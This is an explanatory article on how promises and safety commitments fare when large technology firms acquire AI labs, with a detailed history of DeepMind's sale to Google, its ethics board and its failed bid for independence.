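# Reorganisation and internal conflict at AI labs acquired by large technology firms, and the effect on staff morale and safety commitments

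## Why promises to an AI lab are hard to enforce after a takeover

Large technology firms have taken over many artificial intelligence (AI) labs and start-ups. The best-known case is DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX have since absorbed or reorganised others. At the time of the deal, the larger firm often promises to leave the lab independent, keep its technology out of certain uses, or let outsiders oversee its work. Some of these promises are safety commitments, meaning stated limits or duties that concern the risks of AI. A number of them later lapsed or changed, and staff protested or resigned. It is unclear whether the takeovers caused this, because competition and government pressure also affect independent labs. Whether the promises are kept depends largely on what each side can do to the other after the deal closes.

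### Kinds of takeover

If the buyer only acquires the lab's shares, the lab continues as a subsidiary, a separate legal company whose directors the buyer can appoint. The buyer can instead merge the lab into one of its existing units, in which case the lab may lose its separate management and budget. This can happen years after the purchase. Google kept DeepMind separate until April 2023, then combined it with Google Brain, its own deep-learning team.

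Since 2024, large firms have often used licence-and-hire deals instead of buying start-ups. The firm hires a start-up's founders and leading engineers and pays for a licence to its technology, but the start-up continues to exist. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) contrasts this with the older "acquihire", in which a firm buys a company for its staff and every shareholder gets a share of the price. In a licence-and-hire deal, most of the gain goes to the people who move, while investors and the remaining employees are paid from the licence fee. The pattern began with Microsoft's March 2024 deal with the chatbot start-up Inflection AI. Nearly all of Inflection's seventy employees left for Microsoft, which paid $620 million for a licence and $30 million for an agreement not to sue (Fridman, 2026, *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*).

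Hiring a lab's staff and licensing its technology, rather than buying the company, also saves time. Under the US Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976, parties to a large enough acquisition must notify the competition authorities and wait before they close it. Firms that hire and license have proceeded as if the Act did not apply to them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took a broader view in September 2024. Its *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* treats the deal as a merger because taking on a team with its know-how may be enough to count as one, even without other assets. The CMA then cleared the deal. In the United States, according to Mondaq's *The HSR Rollercoaster*, the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comment on such deals in March 2026 and expected to propose new filing rules by the end of the year.

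Competition review would not protect a safety commitment, because the CMA was examining the market for chatbots and the models underneath them. The form of the deal is also a problem, since any limits a start-up wrote into its charter or policies stay with that company when its staff take their knowledge to an employer that never agreed to those limits.

### Why labs sell and why firms buy

Labs sell because frontier research needs computing power and salaries that few of them can afford alone. Fridman describes both as scarce and notes that Meta reportedly offered recruits a fixed allotment of graphics processors for their own research. The same article cites press reports of researchers negotiating pay packages of $250 million. Buyers want the labs' researchers because few people have worked on the most advanced systems. A firm that hires a whole team also gets people who already work together,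 and gets them before a rival does.

A lab with several potential buyers can insist on written terms, whereas one that is running out of money may have to settle for assurances. Accounts differ on how badly Inflection needed its deal. Fridman presents the start-ups in these deals as successful companies that did not desperately need an exit, and Inflection had raised over $1.5 billion. The CMA, which examined internal documents from both companies, found that Inflection had a very small share of UK chatbot visits, had failed to increase or hold its user numbers, and would have struggled to win customers from its competitors. These documents are better evidence of Inflection's bargaining position than the money it had raised.

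### What an owner acquires

The buyer of a company acquires the right to make its decisions, as well as its computers and code. The classic economic account of that right is Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). No contract can list every decision that will come up, and somebody has to make the ones it leaves out. Grossman and Hart assign those decisions to the owner of the asset and call this power the residual rights of control, or control rights. In their example, a publisher orders a set number of copies from a printer, and new information then makes a second print run profitable. Because the contract has no provision for a second run, the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

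Grossman and Hart's formal model has two firms and two dates. At the first date the firms sign a contract that can settle only who owns what, and each manager *i* puts in an effort *aᵢ* that no court could measure. At the second date the owner of each firm makes that firm's operating decisions, *q₁* and *q₂*. Manager *i*'s benefit, *Bᵢ*[*aᵢ*, *φᵢ*(*q₁*, *q₂*)], depends on the manager's own effort and on *φᵢ*, the combined effect of both firms' decisions, which someone else may control. The two sides can bargain again at the second date, and the model assumes that they reach the efficient outcome. But an owner can refuse to cooperate, so ownership affects how they split the gains, and a manager who expects a poor share puts in less effort at the start. If firm 1 owns firm 2, manager 1 puts in too much effort and manager 2 too little. Common ownership is worthwhile when one manager's effort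 matters far more than the other's.

If firm 2 is an AI lab, the model predicts that the owner's power to interfere is enough to make the lab's leaders put in somewhat less effort, even before the owner has broken any promise.

Grossman and Hart argue that an owner "cannot commit himself to intervene selectively", meaning only where it helps both sides, because control rights are the powers that nobody could spell out beforehand in an enforceable contract.

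The American insurance industry shows how the weaker side may keep some leverage. An agent who owns the list of clients can move them to another insurer if the company's service gets worse. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 per cent of premiums in property and casualty insurance, where renewals depend heavily on the agent's work, but only about 12 per cent in life insurance, where they depend on it much less. A researcher's skill is rather like a client list that no buyer can take away. The owner of a lab has the processors and the model files, but the staff can leave with what they know, which gives them leverage over the owner even without a contract.

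### Four forms of promise

A promise to an acquired lab is meant to limit the owner's control over some decisions. How well it works depends a good deal on its legal form.

| Form | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | Can outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The parties, in court | The parties, by agreement | Seldom, unless the contract is public or someone sues |
| Board with legal powers | Its members, as far as their powers reach | Whoever can replace the members or amend the founding documents | Sometimes, if members speak out or sue |
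| Published policy | Usually nobody outside the firm, unless a regulator finds the statement misleading | The firm, at will | Changes of wording, yes; conduct, less often |
| Spoken assurance | In practice, almost nobody | The speaker, or a successor who never gave it | No; only those who heard it can tell |

A purchase can leave no one to enforce even a contract term, which looks like the strongest of these promises. Once the buyer owns the lab, the lab's managers answer to the company they would have to sue, and the former shareholders have already been paid, so they may have little reason to sue. A board with its own powers is meant to solve this problem.

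Such boards are rare, and the fullest test of one has been at Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. The merger agreement set up an independent board to guard the company's social mission, and van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, calls the agreement unique for doing so. Food Online (2000) reported at the time that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement. According to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), a court filing by one side in the later dispute, Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing.

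Few AI labs could hope for better terms, and relations were stable for about two decades. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), they began to deteriorate in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Ben & Jerry's and several of its directors later sued, alleging that Unilever had censored statements on Gaza and pushed out a sympathetic chief executive. Unilever denied both. In August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the "plain meaning" of the agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors.

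Within days the company named three new directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Co-founder Ben Cohen argued that the company had added the directors improperly, but a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement.

The case continues, and the directors may still challenge new rules on who can sit on the board. But the two claims that survived in full both concern missed payments. A contract can state an exact sum of money, but it is much harder to specify in advance which political statements a subsidiary may make or how an AI system may be used.

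A published policy, such as Google's AI Principles for its own use of AI, has little legal force, but anyone can compare this year's text with last year's to see what has changed. Spoken assurances leave no public text to compare. Sale agreements also commonly say that the written text replaces anything the parties told each other beforehand, so a founder who relied on a chief executive's word may have nothing to present in court.

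### What safety commitments cover

Commitments also differ in what they require of the owner. A ban on certain uses, such as weapons or surveillance, is the easiest to check, unless people disagree about what counts as a weapon. It is also the commitment that most visibly leads to lost revenue once customers want the banned uses. An oversight body constrains the owner little as long as it agrees with management. Its value depends on who picks the members, which documents they can demand, and whether anyone has to act on their findings.

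A lab that commits to testing and disclosure agrees to check a model for dangerous capabilities before release or to publish what it found. Outsiders will notice if a report is missing, but they can seldom tell whether the tests were thorough or whether the lab cut them short to meet a launch date.

A promise of protected research reserves staff, computing power or the freedom to publish for work that may never yield a product. It is perhaps the easiest promise to break, because the owner can give the processors to a product team quarter after quarter without announcing anything.

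### Autonomy and coordination

Even a well-meaning owner can have reasons to interfere. The buyer of a small technology firm wants to combine the firm's work with its own, which takes coordination, but also wants the firm to keep inventing, which takes autonomy. *Organizing for Innovation* (Puranam, Singh and Zollo, 2006) found that integrating an acquired firm into the buyer's structure lowered the rate of new product launches among firms that had launched nothing before the sale, and among all acquired firms immediately after the sale. The harm disappeared as the firm's line of innovation matured.

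*Maximizing the benefit from technology-based acquisitions*, a note for managers from Penn State's Farrell Center, draws on the same article to advise leaving a firm alone while it is still exploring, then integrating it promptly between bursts of exploration. It calls a gradual transition a mistake. The note goes further than the article's abstract, which says that the harm fades, and says that integration improves results once a firm has products on the market. In a follow-up, Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri (2009) observe that integration can destroy the capabilities the buyer paid for.

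These studies measured innovation, so their findings do not apply directly to safety or morale. They do suggest that a promise of independence is easier to keep while a lab is doing open-ended research, because the owner then has commercial reasons to leave it alone. Those reasons weaken once the research produces something that can be sold, so a lab may lose its autonomy as a result of successful research.

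### When an owner keeps a promise: an invented example

Where no court will enforce a promise, the owner's self-interest has to do the work. Grossman and Hart treat the relationship between the firms as a single event and so leave reputation out of their model, though they note that it can help to enforce unwritten agreements whether or not one firm owns the other. A simple condition brings it in. The owner keeps the promise while

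*G* < *n* × *c* + *p* × *r*

Here *G* is the gain from breaking the promise, *n* the number of staff who would resign over it, *c* the cost of replacing each one, *p* the chance that the breach becomes public, and *r* the damage to the owner's reputation if it does.

This example uses a hypothetical lab of 200 researchers whose owner has promised never to sell its technology to armed forces. All the figures below are invented and in millions of dollars.

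| Situation | Gain from breach | Loss from departures | Expected loss of reputation | Total loss | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after the takeover | 40 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 0.5 × 60 = 30 | 80 | Keep |
| The technology becomes valuable | 400 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 30 | 80 | Break |
| Valuable, and researchers are scarce | 400 | 10 × 40 = 400 | 30 | 430 | Keep |
| Valuable and scarce, but few have anywhere better to go | 400 | 2 × 40 = 80 | 30 | 110 | Break |

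At first, the owner has no financial reason to break the promise unless it would gain more than $80 million by doing so. The owner may make the promise sincerely and expect it to last. Then the military market grows tenfold, and keeping the promise costs far more than breaking it. A shortage of staff can reverse this result, because ten resignations now cost $400 million. In practice, an AI boom raises both the value of the technology and the price of researchers, and the promise survives only if the price of researchers rises as fast.

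An enforceable contract would help, up to a point. Suppose it set a $300 million penalty and the lab had an even chance of collecting it. The expected penalty of $150 million would raise the gain needed to make a breach worthwhile from $80 million to $230 million, so an owner who stood to gain $400 million would still profit from one. An owner can also lower the cost of a breach by keeping it quiet, by making changes in steps too small for staff to resign over, or by paying staff in shares that they forfeit when they leave.

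How many researchers would resign over a broken promise depends on where else they could work. Fridman cites economic research in which buying companies for their staff gives the buyers power over the labour market, because fewer independent employers then compete for the same specialists. Each time a large firm absorbs a lab, researchers at other labs have one fewer alternative employer.

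## The terms of DeepMind's sale and its first oversight board, 2014–2015

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could handle the full range of problems that people can. In 2013 the company had very little money and no product or revenue, but several wealthy buyers were interested in it. They were attracted by a DeepMind program that learned to play old Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, without being told the rules, and outplayed humans at Pong, Breakout and Enduro.

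### Why the founders sold

Hassabis has explained the sale in financial terms. According to Mint's *Why Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014* (2026), he estimated that keeping up with the large technology firms would take about $7 billion, when he could barely raise $10 million. Those firms were also offering up to $10 million to researchers who earned $100,000 at DeepMind. In an interview for Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), he said the founders knew they were "sort of underselling", but that Google's computing power would bring AGI closer.

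These are recollections from twelve years later, and hindsight may have influenced the $7 billion figure, but DeepMind was short of money. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a history of DeepMind by a journalist who had long access to Hassabis, puts the lab's yearly wage bill soon after the sale at $260 million, about six times everything DeepMind had spent in its first three years.

Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did, but in Mallaby's book Hassabis concludes that AI mattered no more to Mark Zuckerberg than virtual reality or 3D printing. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, said in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017) that the founders also chose Google partly because it promised a neutral board to oversee their work on ethics and safety. Tallinn had not seen the negotiations, and his remark does not establish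 that Facebook refused to offer such a board.

A third approach came from Elon Musk, who had put $5 million into DeepMind as a way to monitor it and was dismayed to learn at the end of 2013 that Google meant to buy it. According to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), Musk and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the deal, and spent an hour on Skype in a closet at a Los Angeles party urging Hassabis not to let Larry Page, Google's chief executive, control the future of AI. They could not offer Google's computing power, or any certainty of paying for it year after year.

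### The price

The sale became public on 26 January 2014, and reports of the price have ranged from about $400 million to $650 million. The Information, a technology news site, put it at more than $500 million that day, and Fortune (2023) gives $500 million. The Guardian's figure of £400 million agrees with Mallaby's of $650 million, since a pound was then worth about $1.65. Mallaby also reports what each founder received ($136 million for Hassabis, $34 million for Suleyman and $29 million for Legg), which makes the $650 million figure the best supported of the four.

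### The conditions

Neither Google nor DeepMind has published the sale agreement, so its terms are known from leaks, interviews and the recollections of people who negotiated it. Mallaby gives the fullest account. Hassabis insisted on running the lab himself, keeping its own culture and hiring methods, and staying in London. He and Suleyman also demanded a ban on military use and an ethics and safety board that would include the founders and eminent outsiders. The board was meant to dilute Google's control of the technology. Google's leaders were willing to think about the dangers of AI but preferred to do so themselves.

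| Condition | Form, as reported | Who reported it | Text published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No military use | A term of the acquisition agreement | Hassabis, as quoted by a former employee; Mallaby | No |
| Ethics and safety board | A commitment made as part of the deal, later described as a separate written agreement | The Information, from two people familiar with the deal; Tallinn, in The Guardian; a 2019 magazine article | No |
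| Work to stay in London, under DeepMind's own management | A demand that Google met; no report establishes whether it was a contract term | Mallaby | No |

Only one sentence of the military ban has become public, and only at second hand. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind over its 2026 contract with the Pentagon, writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis said the agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes."

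If that is accurate, the ban went well beyond weapons and would have covered software for sorting intelligence reports or planning an army's supplies. But it applied only to technology that came out of DeepMind, so Google's other AI teams could work for any customer. The sentence leaves unclear whether the ban covered systems that both groups had helped to build.

In December 2013 Google bought seven robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics, which held contracts with the US military. Ten days after the DeepMind sale, Lin and Selinger (2014), two specialists in the ethics of technology, asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* whether the purchase was part of the same plan or Google only wanted a better search engine. They could only guess at the answer, and at what DeepMind's founders feared so much that they had insisted on an ethics board.

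### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

In March 2019 Hal Hodson described the board's powers in more detail in *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist. He reported that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, under which the ethics board would control any AGI that DeepMind created. Futurism, summarising the article, inferred that such a system might stay with Hassabis and his team instead of becoming another Google technology.

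This would be a remarkable agreement, because Google would have paid about $650 million for a lab while giving up control rights over the most valuable thing it might invent. Hodson relied on anonymous sources, so the claim needs support from other sources.

Some support comes from Don Harrison, who handled the deal for Google. He told Mallaby that he had to persuade Google's board to accept both the price and an unusual governance structure that would weaken Google's control over DeepMind. He warned Page and Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, that the arrangement had no precedent. Both shared his worries at first, then sided with Hassabis. Harrison spoke on the record and had no obvious motive to exaggerate how much Google gave away. His account makes it likely that Google accepted real written limits on its control, though he does not give their wording.

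It is much less clear how the agreement would have worked in practice. Someone would have had to decide that a given system was AGI, and researchers have never agreed on a definition. The reported power also did not cover systems that fall short of AGI, though a company can earn a great deal from them. No report explains how a board would take charge of a program that ran on Google's computers.

DeepMind described the board far more modestly in public. When The Guardian asked about it in January 2016, Hassabis called it "an internal board" whose purpose at that stage was to educate its members. A year later a spokesperson said that DeepMind wanted independent experts from outside AI, and that it took time to teach them the subject. Members who were still learning the basics were not ready to supervise anyone, though the contract may have given the board strong powers that it had no occasion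 to use.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The only publicly described meeting took place at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Isaacson writes that Page had agreed to set up a "safety council" with Musk as a member. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others attended. Isaacson calls it the council's first and only meeting, and reports that Musk thought the whole thing was worthless.

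The date of the council's meeting affects the explanation of why Musk helped found OpenAI. Isaacson describes the meeting before Musk's efforts to counter Google, which included private dinners and a talk with President Obama in May 2015. That order suggests that Musk found the council useless and looked for something better, which led him to found OpenAI with Sam Altman as a rival lab. Mallaby's book instead puts the meeting in August 2015, after Altman had suggested to Musk in a May email that someone other than Google should be the first to build advanced AI. On this dating, Musk was considering a competitor before he heard DeepMind's plans at the meeting.

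Hassabis came to see it that way. In the book he is angry because he had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith and believed they had used what they heard to double-cross him. Hoffman was among OpenAI's first backers. Each version favours its author's main source, since Isaacson was writing Musk's biography and Mallaby was writing about Hassabis. The August date is consistent with the May email, and together they are evidence against the idea that one bad meeting produced OpenAI. Musk's distrust of Page also predated the meeting. The two had quarrelled at Musk's birthday party in 2013 over whether it would matter if machines replaced humanity.

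OpenAI (2024) dates its start as a non-profit to November 2015 and its public launch to December. In the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk pushes to announce a $1 billion commitment because $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI also recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's most valued researchers, for a salary of $1.9 million and a large starting bonus. According to Musk's account in Fortune, Page took this as a betrayal and stopped seeing him.

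After that, the group could hardly have met again with the same members, because an outside overseer needs to see confidential plans and no company will show those to the founders of a competitor. Google might have avoided the problem by choosing people with no stake in the industry. Instead, it chose from the small circle of wealthy men who knew about AI early, several of whom wanted to build it.

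Yet Hassabis told The Guardian in January 2016, the month after OpenAI's launch, that DeepMind had convened its ethics board and that it was "progressing very well". This was misleading if the SpaceX gathering was the board's only meeting. But he may have meant a different group, made up of insiders and newly chosen experts, since Isaacson's "safety council" may not have been the ethics board in the sale agreement. DeepMind refused to name the members or say when they met, so outsiders could not tell which was true.

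The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the case for such oversight, defended the silence in The Guardian. He argued that because the board was there for long-term questions, setting it up well mattered more than setting it up fast. That is a fair defence of a slow start, but it does not explain why the names had to stay secret. Outsiders have little reason to trust a promise of oversight if they cannot find out whether the board has any members.

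### Who could have enforced the terms

If the military ban was part of the acquisition agreement, the people who sold DeepMind could in principle have sued over a breach. Like most sellers, they had little reason to sue once Google had paid them and employed the founders. They would also have struggled to prove a loss in court, since military use would not have cost them any money. A judge might have ordered Google to stop, but only if one of its own senior employees had been willing to request the order.

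Google could also have questioned whether the terms were lawful if anyone had tried to enforce them. Harrison, a lawyer who negotiated for Google, told Mallaby he was unsure whether a company could sign a contract that kept it from doing the best it could for its shareholders, and feared that they would sue. He was probably too cautious. Google was a Delaware corporation, and that state's courts seldom overrule directors who accept a restriction in good faith to obtain something valuable. Page and Brin also held more than half of the shareholders' votes.

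The ethics board had the strongest formal powers, but it could not use them in 2014 and 2015 because they concerned AGI, which did not exist. Its independence was also doubtful. In 2016 an interviewer asked Suleyman what gave Google the right to choose the members without any oversight. According to Nature World News (2016), a minor outlet whose report is thin, Suleyman replied that he had put the same point to Page. If Google did choose the members, it could have picked people who would never oppose it.

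Board members who do object may find that they can only resign. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned (Schuett, 2023, *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*). Those resignations were public, but DeepMind's board was secret, so a member could have quit without anyone outside noticing.

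The promise to keep the lab in London needed less legal protection than the others. Anyone could see whether Google was keeping it, and Google had a commercial reason to do so, since many of the lab's researchers would have left if forced to move to California.

Google's need to keep Hassabis protected the other terms in much the same way. Harrison told Mallaby that Google could accept the departure of the founder or chief executive in up to half of its acquisitions, but not in DeepMind's case. He said Google would never have agreed to the structure without complete confidence that Hassabis was the future of its AI strategy. The threat of his resignation alone might have been enough to make Google keep its promises in 2014, whereas the invented example in the previous section required ten resignations.

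OpenAI's arrival strengthened that threat because it gave Hassabis's researchers a well-funded alternative to the large technology firms. But the protection lasted only as long as Google needed Hassabis more than the freedom it had given up in the sale, and as long as he was prepared to leave over a breach. He and Suleyman wanted stronger protection, and soon began negotiating to make DeepMind legally separate from Google.

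## DeepMind's attempt to gain legal independence, 2015–2021

In August 2015 Google announced that it would become one of the subsidiaries of a new holding company, Alphabet. Larry Page became chief executive of Alphabet and Sundar Pichai of Google, which kept search, advertising, Android and YouTube. Ventures that had little to do with those businesses, such as Calico, which studies ageing, were now separate subsidiaries with their own chief executives. DeepMind also had little to do with advertising, and Hassabis and Suleyman saw the reorganisation as a chance to ask for a new structure for the lab.

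Their plan was code-named Project Mario. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* gives the fullest account of it, but covers the lab's side of the negotiation in more detail than Google's.

A move from Google to Alphabet would have changed little by itself, because DeepMind would still have had a single shareholder. It would have confirmed the lab's direct line to Page. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson calls Page "the closest thing that Hassabis has to a boss" and considers him a sympathiser. The move could also have drawn the attention of Ruth Porat, Alphabet's chief financial officer, who was watching its loss-making subsidiaries. After Alphabet put its internet provider, Google Fiber, on hold, AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be "Porated" as well.

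The founders therefore wanted to change who made the decisions. The original ethics board reportedly had power only over AGI, so Google kept its ordinary rights as owner over everything the lab produced before AGI.

### The nine-seat board

Under the proposed design, nine people would have governed DeepMind: three from the lab, three from Alphabet and three independent members. With a simple majority rule, if DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed, each would have needed the support of two independents to reach five votes.

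| Independents who back DeepMind | DeepMind's votes | Alphabet's votes | Winner | Chance if each independent is equally likely to back either side | Chance if each has a 40% chance of backing DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | DeepMind | 12.5% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | DeepMind | 37.5% | 28.8% |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | Alphabet | 37.5% | 43.2% |
| 0 | 3 | 6 | Alphabet | 12.5% | 21.6% |

If each independent had decided separately and backed DeepMind with probability *p*, DeepMind would have won a contested vote with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. That comes to 50 per cent if the independents favoured neither side (*p* = 0.5) and 35 per cent if they leaned slightly towards Alphabet (*p* = 0.4).

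These odds assume that each side votes as a block. If one of DeepMind's three members sided with Alphabet, the lab would need all three independents to reach five votes, and its chance with undecided independents would fall from 50 to 12.5 per cent. Alphabet's chance would fall by the same amount if one of its members sided with DeepMind, but it had more means of preventing that. DeepMind's members would presumably have been senior staff whom Alphabet paid. According to Hodson, Hassabis's stock from the sale was probably worth about £100 million, and a source close to the company suggested that Alphabet had made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with their money. DeepMind had no comparable hold over Alphabet's executives.

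If one independent member were absent and the other two split, the vote would tie at four each, and a tied motion normally fails. Whoever wrote the list of decisions that needed the board's approval would therefore have had as much influence as several members. For example, a tie would block Alphabet from selling one of the lab's systems to an army if the sale needed the board's approval, but would let the sale go ahead if Alphabet could sell unless the board objected.

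It would also matter who chose the three independents. If Alphabet could appoint them alone, it might start each dispute with six votes on its side. If each side named one and they agreed on the third, the two sides' nominees would probably cancel each other out, leaving the third to settle most disputes. Under the fairer-sounding rule that both sides must approve all three, either side could keep a seat empty by rejecting every candidate, and would have a reason to do so whenever a tie suited it.

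Company law posed a larger problem than the count of board votes. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, a simple majority of shareholders' votes can remove a director, whatever the company has promised that director, unless the company's constitution gives someone extra votes on the question. A 75 per cent majority can rewrite the constitution. A sole shareholder has both majorities. If Alphabet kept all the shares with their usual rights, it could lose a board vote five to four and then replace the five directors who had outvoted it. Alphabet could have promised by contract never to do this, but somebody would have had to enforce the contract. At Ben & Jerry's, even an independent board set up by a merger agreement could not sue on the company's behalf.

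Alphabet would also have kept control of the budget. Even a board that could stop Alphabet from using a system could not have made the company pay for the next year's processors unless it had already agreed to.

### Designs that changed the ownership

Later proposals addressed ownership directly. One was for a "global interest company", which would serve the world ahead of any shareholder. According to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, the options that DeepMind's leaders put forward included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. The founders reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021).

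The negotiators never completed any of these designs, so the table shows what each legal form would ordinarily imply.

| Design | Votes | Money | Control of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet subsidiary with a nine-seat board | Three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independents | Alphabet covers the losses and owns any profit | The board decides whatever its rules reserve to it, and Alphabet decides the rest |
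| Partial spin-out | Usually in proportion to shares | Alphabet and new investors share the costs and any profit | The new company owns it, and Google uses what a contract allows |
| Global interest company in a non-profit form | Members or trustees, who hold no shares | Grants, sales or a long contract with Google, and no dividends | The company owns it, and Google needs a licence |
| New lab with outside backers | The founders and their backers | The backers' pledges | Alphabet keeps the existing code and patents unless it agrees to sell them |

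In a partial spin-out, Alphabet's control over DeepMind would have depended on the size of its remaining stake. With 60 per cent of the shares, it could still have won every ordinary vote and chosen the directors. But changing the constitution required 75 per cent, so if the founders had included a ban on military work or a seat for independents, the other shareholders could have blocked its removal. That protection would have lasted only while they stayed united, and those who had invested to make money might have sold their shares to Alphabet at a good price.

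British non-profit groups often use a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises to pay a small sum if the company fails, and the members elect the directors. Since there are no shares, no one can buy a majority. This structure would have protected DeepMind from Alphabet and from any later bidder, but Alphabet would have had to give up the whole company in return for a licence.

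The licence would have solved one problem left over from 2014, which was that no one was well placed to enforce the military ban. A separate DeepMind would have owned the technology and could have sued Google for using it in ways the licence prohibited. But the founders would still have had to foresee which uses to prohibit, and a lab that relied on Google for most of its income would have hesitated to sue.

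### The outside money

The founders looked for other funds so they would not have to rely on Google. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby's book, Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, who had attended the SpaceX meeting, to pledge $1 billion towards taking DeepMind out of Google. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let the lab go.

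DeepMind would have spent Hoffman's $1 billion pledge quickly. The lab lost £282 million in 2017, by Hodson's figures, and would have lost £336 million without the £54 million it billed other Alphabet companies for its services. At that rate, the pledge, worth about £770 million at the time, would have lasted a little over two years. By 2019 the yearly loss had reached £477 million, or around $660 million according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), and $1 billion would have lasted about eighteen months. An endowment that paid out 4 per cent a year would have needed roughly £12 billion to cover the 2019 loss indefinitely.

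Later costs have made the pledge look even smaller. Axios reports that OpenAI projected losses of $14 billion for 2026 alone, and treats Google's cash as DeepMind's great advantage over rivals that still have to raise money. An independent DeepMind could have raised more, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but it would then have faced much the same argument about control with its new investors, some of them probably large technology firms.

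Income of its own would have helped DeepMind become independent. It held exploratory talks with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, about using AI for financial trading, but Hassabis surprised some staff by not making the project a priority, and it eventually ended. Around 2019 he turned down an offer from OpenAI to form a joint venture on advanced AI. His motives in either case are uncertain, but a founder willing to accept almost any terms to leave Google might have pursued both.

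The $1 billion pledge may have been more useful as a threat. Google owned DeepMind's code and could refuse to sell it, but it could not stop the founders from resigning and hiring their colleagues into a new lab, except through any notice periods or restrictions in their contracts. Hassabis could have used the money to pay them, and Hodson reports that many employees felt more loyal to him than to Google. Google had good reason to prefer keeping them in a partly independent lab to losing them to Facebook or Apple.

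Google had to judge whether Hassabis would leave. The earlier promises had seemed safe because Google needed him, but by this stage he also needed Google, since leaving meant starting again without the lab's models or the computing power he had sold the company to get. Hodson thought in 2019 that he was unlikely to leave. The LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history explains his acceptance of Google's control as a decision to put science first. If Google's executives read him the same way, they could refuse his terms without much fear of losing him.

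### Aviemore

In June 2017 DeepMind took its staff to a resort at Aviemore, in the Scottish Highlands. The Press and Journal's *Aviemore on lockdown for Google conference* reported that about 600 people attended, 400 of them DeepMind employees, while Mallaby puts the staff at 500. Private guards watched the entrances, and the resort closed its swimming pool and cinema to the public for the week. The resort would not name its client, and DeepMind declined to comment.

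At a retreat, DeepMind's leaders showed staff a new structure that would make the lab much more independent, although Google had not signed it. Google sent the proposal back after the retreat with heavy amendments, and the original structure never took effect.

The presentation made sense as a tactic. Before it, Google could have refused in private and disappointed only a few executives. Afterwards, a refusal would disappoint several hundred researchers whom other firms were eager to hire, and the founders may have hoped that this would make Google more willing to agree. But the founders also risked their own credibility, because they had given the staff at Aviemore a spoken assurance that they had no power to carry out.

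The amended draft hurt trust between the founders and Google, since the founders had evidently believed a deal was close. It also put them in an awkward position with their employees, because they could either admit they had spoken too soon or keep negotiating and hope to be proved right. The talks went on, and nearly four years passed before Hassabis told the staff that the negotiations had failed.

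The available evidence suggests that few people left over the dispute about independence. Hodson, who spoke to 25 people including current and former employees, counted only three AI engineers who had left in the first months of 2019. He wrote that departures were rare because the work was exciting and the pay was good. His sources also complained about other things, such as the layers of internal approval needed before researchers could submit a paper. The low number of departures suggests that Google could reject the plan without losing many researchers, which would have mattered more in the bargaining than how staff felt. It does not prove that morale was high, particularly where staff had stock they would lose by leaving.

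### The end of the talks

Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019, and Pichai took over the whole group while continuing to run Google. Hassabis had reported to Page, who was sympathetic to DeepMind's independence. The decision now fell to Pichai, who was also responsible for the products that stood to gain most from DeepMind's research. According to Turner, Pichai refused to grant DeepMind independence.

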